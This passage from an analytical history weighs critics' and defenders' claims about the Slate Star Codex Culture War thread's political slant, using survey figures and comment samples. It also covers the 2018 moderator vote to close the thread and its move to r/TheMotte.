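The lack of a rebound in 2019 is weaker evidence than the reviewer suggests. The thread moved straight to r/TheMotte, so its regulars didn't need to look for another place to comment. Those who had come from elsewhere on Reddit had no habit of commenting on the blog to resume. Some of the blog's readers had no such habit either. In the discussion of the review, one recalled following Slate Star Codex without commenting while being active on the subreddits.

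Averages cannot show whether particular people left the blog for the subreddit. That would require tracking individual commenters to see whether they wrote less on the blog as they wrote more on the subreddit. Even this would miss people who, like snipawolf, used a different name in each place.

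## The dispute over the Culture War thread and the 2018 vote

Some of the harshest critics of the Culture War thread had once taken part in it. Several ended up on r/SneerClub, a subreddit devoted to mocking the rationalist community. Its first targets were Yudkowsky and LessWrong. A member later explained that users of r/badphilosophy, a forum for mocking bad philosophy, had been posting about them so often that the subject got its own subreddit. In a discussion on r/SneerClub, probably in 2018, another member noticed that more and more former fans of Slate Star Codex were arriving, and others called them "refugees".

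Some members came to jeer, while others shared the rationalists' goals and wanted to work out what had gone wrong. One of them admitted that a forum for ridiculing any group will attract people who are "hostile by disposition". Lines like "from Nazi to Nazi-curious", one member's summary of the politics in rationalist discussions, were insults rather than serious estimates. But some members also made arguments that did not depend on the insults.

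### The critics' case

A member of r/SneerClub who still liked the rationalist habit of thinking in probabilities complained that much Slate Star Codex writing treated some premise as obviously true and then reasoned carefully from it to a reactionary conclusion. In this member's view, the logic was sound and the sources were often reasonable, but the premise might be false, or true only if one ignored the context. The member first noticed the pattern when the premise was that some races are smarter than others, and then began to see it everywhere.

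The argument is especially strong against the thread because its rules mostly governed how people argued. Moderators could require politeness and evidence, but someone who met both standards could repeat the same bad premise every week, however often others had answered it.

Former participants described this in the comments on Aaronson's blog in February 2019. One, whom Aaronson addressed as "sad anon", had argued against white nationalists in the thread for more than two years and concluded that his side had lost, "because the racists outnumbered us and they have infinite time". He said other liberals found better things to do, leaving those who remained more outnumbered and more exposed to insults, until he gave up too. Another former participant was worn down by debating the same studies with people known to want an ethnostate, a country reserved for one ethnic group. Pointing out what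 they wanted was against the rules and could lead to a ban. This person disliked the sneering at r/SneerClub but moved there because its members would call a white nationalist a white nationalist.

The critics also objected to how users voted on comments. Sad anon linked to a defense of white nationalism that had drawn praise and hardly any counterargument. Sad anon said that comments like it were heavily upvoted, while replies to them were downvoted. Sad anon admitted to cherry-picking the examples, so they don't show how common such comments were, but they are evidence that the thread's racists had some support from other users.

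Sad anon mainly objected to Alexander's denial that the thread had a slant, and did not much blame him for giving these people a platform. If readers believe a forum is balanced and reasonable, they may take its prevailing opinion for the result of a fair debate. Sad anon compared his denial to recommending a blog where opponents of climate science debate scientists, and praising its diversity of views without mentioning which side its audience favors.

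Some critics went further and suspected that the wider Slate Star Codex community led people into white nationalism. In *Off to see the Wizards*, an r/SneerClub discussion from a few years later, members considered data on how 44 people had become white nationalists. The members were worried about "human biodiversity", a label for the claim that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Only one of the 44 had come by way of Slate Star Codex, and a single case can't show that the blog, let alone the Culture War thread, was the cause.

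### The participants' case

The thread's defenders conceded much of the criticism. In testimonials Alexander published on Slate Star Codex, yrrosimyarin accepted nearly every criticism of the thread but still considered it the most civil forum of its kind. Another user, c_o_r_b_a, agreed that it contained racist and stupid posts, but had found discussions there unlike any elsewhere on the internet.

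Their best argument, made by honeypuppy, was that people should judge the thread against ordinary political discussion online, which tends to produce echo chambers or flame wars. People were going to argue about race and immigration somewhere, and a thread with many bad comments could still be better than the places they would otherwise use. Zornau thought that closing the thread would leave many participants with nowhere to discuss these subjects.

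darwin2500 made the most specific claim of a benefit. This participant had learned what political opponents believed, had sharpened their own views by defending them, and had passed the results on to several dozen young people sympathetic to social justice. If that is accurate, some of the thread's value went to people who never read it.

Alexander chose the testimonials, which were unlikely to include any from people who had left in disgust. One of the former participants on Aaronson's blog thought he should have read more accounts by leftists who had quit. werttrew, who praised the thread's "wonderful conversational quality", was a moderator of the subreddit.

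Aaronson had less of a stake in the thread, which he found "an unreadable mess". He spent some hours reading it to understand the controversy and found appalling comments, but about half the time somebody was calmly arguing against them. He wondered how many places on the internet still worked that way. Sad anon replied that he had written some of those calm arguments himself, and that they had failed.

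The two may have been describing the same exchanges. A visitor would see a bad comment with a good answer underneath, while a regular would also see the same comment return the following week and the person who answered it eventually leave. The value of the answers depends largely on whether they changed the minds of silent readers, and sad anon did not know whether they had.

### How right-wing the thread was

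Alexander replied to the charge of bias with figures from his readers' survey, which had asked who took part in the thread. Of those who did, 51% placed themselves left of center and 49% right of center. About 14% viewed Trump at all favorably, when about 40% of Americans approved of him. About 7% identified as alt-right, and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. He also reported that 13% were against homosexuality and 9% opposed using transgender people's preferred pronouns.

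Few of the respondents on the right called themselves conservatives. More chose the label libertarian or neoreactionary, the latter being a technocratic movement that opposes democracy. The survey told people to pick neoreactionary if they wanted a society more like Singapore, which may have drawn in some who would never have used the word. This mix makes the low support for Trump less reassuring, because someone who distrusts democracy can dislike a populist president and still hold the views on race that the critics complained about.

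The figures apparently come from the 2019 survey. Slate Star Codex's *Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey* (2018) invited anyone who had read a post on the blog before 27 December 2018. Participants who had come from elsewhere on Reddit and never read the blog were therefore ineligible, and nobody knows which way they leaned. Eligible participants could also choose not to answer.

A more serious problem is that the survey counted people rather than the comments that readers of the thread saw. If each person on the right had written twice as many comments as each person on the left, for example, the 49% on the right would have supplied about 66% of the comments. The critics had some reason to suspect such a difference. They pointed to an analysis of the 2018 survey in which right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among frequent commenters. But as sad anon acknowledged, that analysis covered the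 blog's own comment section, which had different users.

Similarly, if the 7% of participants who identified as alt-right commented at the average rate, they would have written about 210 comments in a week with 3,000, or 30 a day. Someone who read the thread daily would have seen their comments regularly. Another critic added that people can hold alt-right views, or vote for comments that express them, without accepting the label.

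Alexander also picked ten comments at random and judged four to be neutral, three left-wing or liberal, and three conservative. Ten comments are far too few to estimate the thread's political balance. Three conservative comments in ten are consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% exact interval). A sample of 100 would have narrowed the uncertainty to about ten percentage points either way.

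Sad anon also objected that most comments "talk about nothing", a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. A test for racism would have to sample only comments that expressed an opinion about race, and then look at how people had voted on them. Nobody seems to have done this. A defender of the thread cited the results of a political quiz that members had taken, but sad anon replied that the quiz was known for placing almost everyone in the same left-libertarian corner.

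When someone alleged a bias against transgender people in particular, Alexander counted mentions of the subject in three weeks of threads. He found five, none of them hostile. Five is surprisingly few for such busy threads, especially since gender was one of their main subjects. Reddit at first loads only part of a very long discussion, so he may have unknowingly searched only a fraction of the comments.

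Alexander accepted that many people had experienced the thread as right-wing. His "working theory" was that most of those he talked to were liberals from the San Francisco Bay Area who had never used a forum with a substantial number of right-wingers, so an even balance felt "scarily conservative" to them. This could well explain a newcomer's first impression, but it is a poor explanation for sad anon, who had two years to adjust.

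Aaronson suggested that decent readers might be seeking out whatever outraged them and skipping the rest, as he had done with r/SneerClub. This could have made the worst comments seem more common than they were, but it would not explain why they received upvotes.

The crudest version of the charge was that most participants were on the far right, which the survey makes unlikely. The political balance of comments and votes is still unknown, but reports from people who spent years in the thread suggest that it was further to the right than the membership.

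### The 2018 vote

Alexander was the best-known person associated with the thread. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that claims about neo-Nazis dominating the thread grew into similar claims about the subreddit, then the blog's readers, and finally him. He did not think a better balance of comments would have helped, because people who dislike a host will publicize the worst comments they can find, and opinions that make up 1% of a forum can become all that outsiders hear about it.

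The reason he gave publicly was that people had harassed and threatened him over the thread and that he had suffered a nervous breakdown. He acknowledged that his own opinions and misjudgments had provoked some of the hostility.

Friends were meanwhile advising Alexander to cut his ties with the thread, partly because the association was hurting them socially too. One was Aaronson, who wrote on 27 February 2019 that he had given this advice four months earlier, or about late October 2018. He reasoned that it did not matter who was right about the thread's politics, because if the thread was valuable, it would keep its value elsewhere, and if ethnic separatists had taken it over, Alexander should not want his name on it. This argument holds only if a forum can move without losing the people who make it worth reading. Several attempts to gather the rationalist diaspora in a new place had already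 failed for lack of users.

Alexander also had a more hopeful reason. He had come to think that his blog could contribute to "really important things", namely AI, effective charity and meta-science (the study of how research works and how to improve it). He expected contributing to be harder while he was the target of a campaign.

Around October 2018 he asked some of the moderators what they thought of moving the thread to a forum with no connection to the blog or the subreddit. The first few he asked liked the idea, and some had had similar experiences. One moderator, a college teacher, feared for his job as long as the subreddit was associated with the thread, even though he took no part in it.

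The moderators who worked most closely on the thread were strongly opposed. They said it was a unique place for important conversations, that most of the comments and commenters were inoffensive, and that one should not give in to people who use threats. The point about inoffensive comments was a weak answer to Alexander, whose trouble came from the small share that outsiders publicized. The point about threats was harder to dismiss, because if pressure worked once, people would have a reason to try it again. Alexander later hesitated to publish his account because he feared showing his attackers that they were getting to him. He wrote that he respected the moderators' objections, but less so "from the middle of a nervous breakdown".

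A group that Scott Alexander calls "the top nine mods and other stakeholders" voted 5 to 4 to remove the thread. He does not name them or say whether he voted. One changed vote would have reversed the result, although moderators of a forum named after his blog might have found it awkward to refuse him for long.

Working out the details took another three months, and the thread closed a few weeks before Alexander published his account on Slate Star Codex on 22 February 2019. The vote therefore probably took place in late October or November 2018. Many participants were angry about the closure and demanded reasons from the moderators. Alexander wrote his account to give participants the explanation he had promised.

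### The move to r/TheMotte

Moderators who had wanted to keep the thread, led by ZorbaTHut, cjet79 and baj2235, set up r/TheMotte to continue it. The name comes from the "motte-and-bailey", a maneuver in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one under pressure. r/TheMotte's *What is this place?* asked members to make only defensible claims from the start.

Years later, a participant in The Motte's *Thought this would be useful* described the split as a compromise that kept political discussion "several steps away" from Alexander's identity. Alexander reduced that distance a little by advertising the new subreddit in his farewell post, hoping the attacks would make it more popular. One critic on Aaronson's blog objected that Alexander was helping the community grow while giving up on restraining its worst members.

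Alexander had partly shared the fear that the thread would not survive the move, but after a week the top post on r/TheMotte had 4,243 comments.
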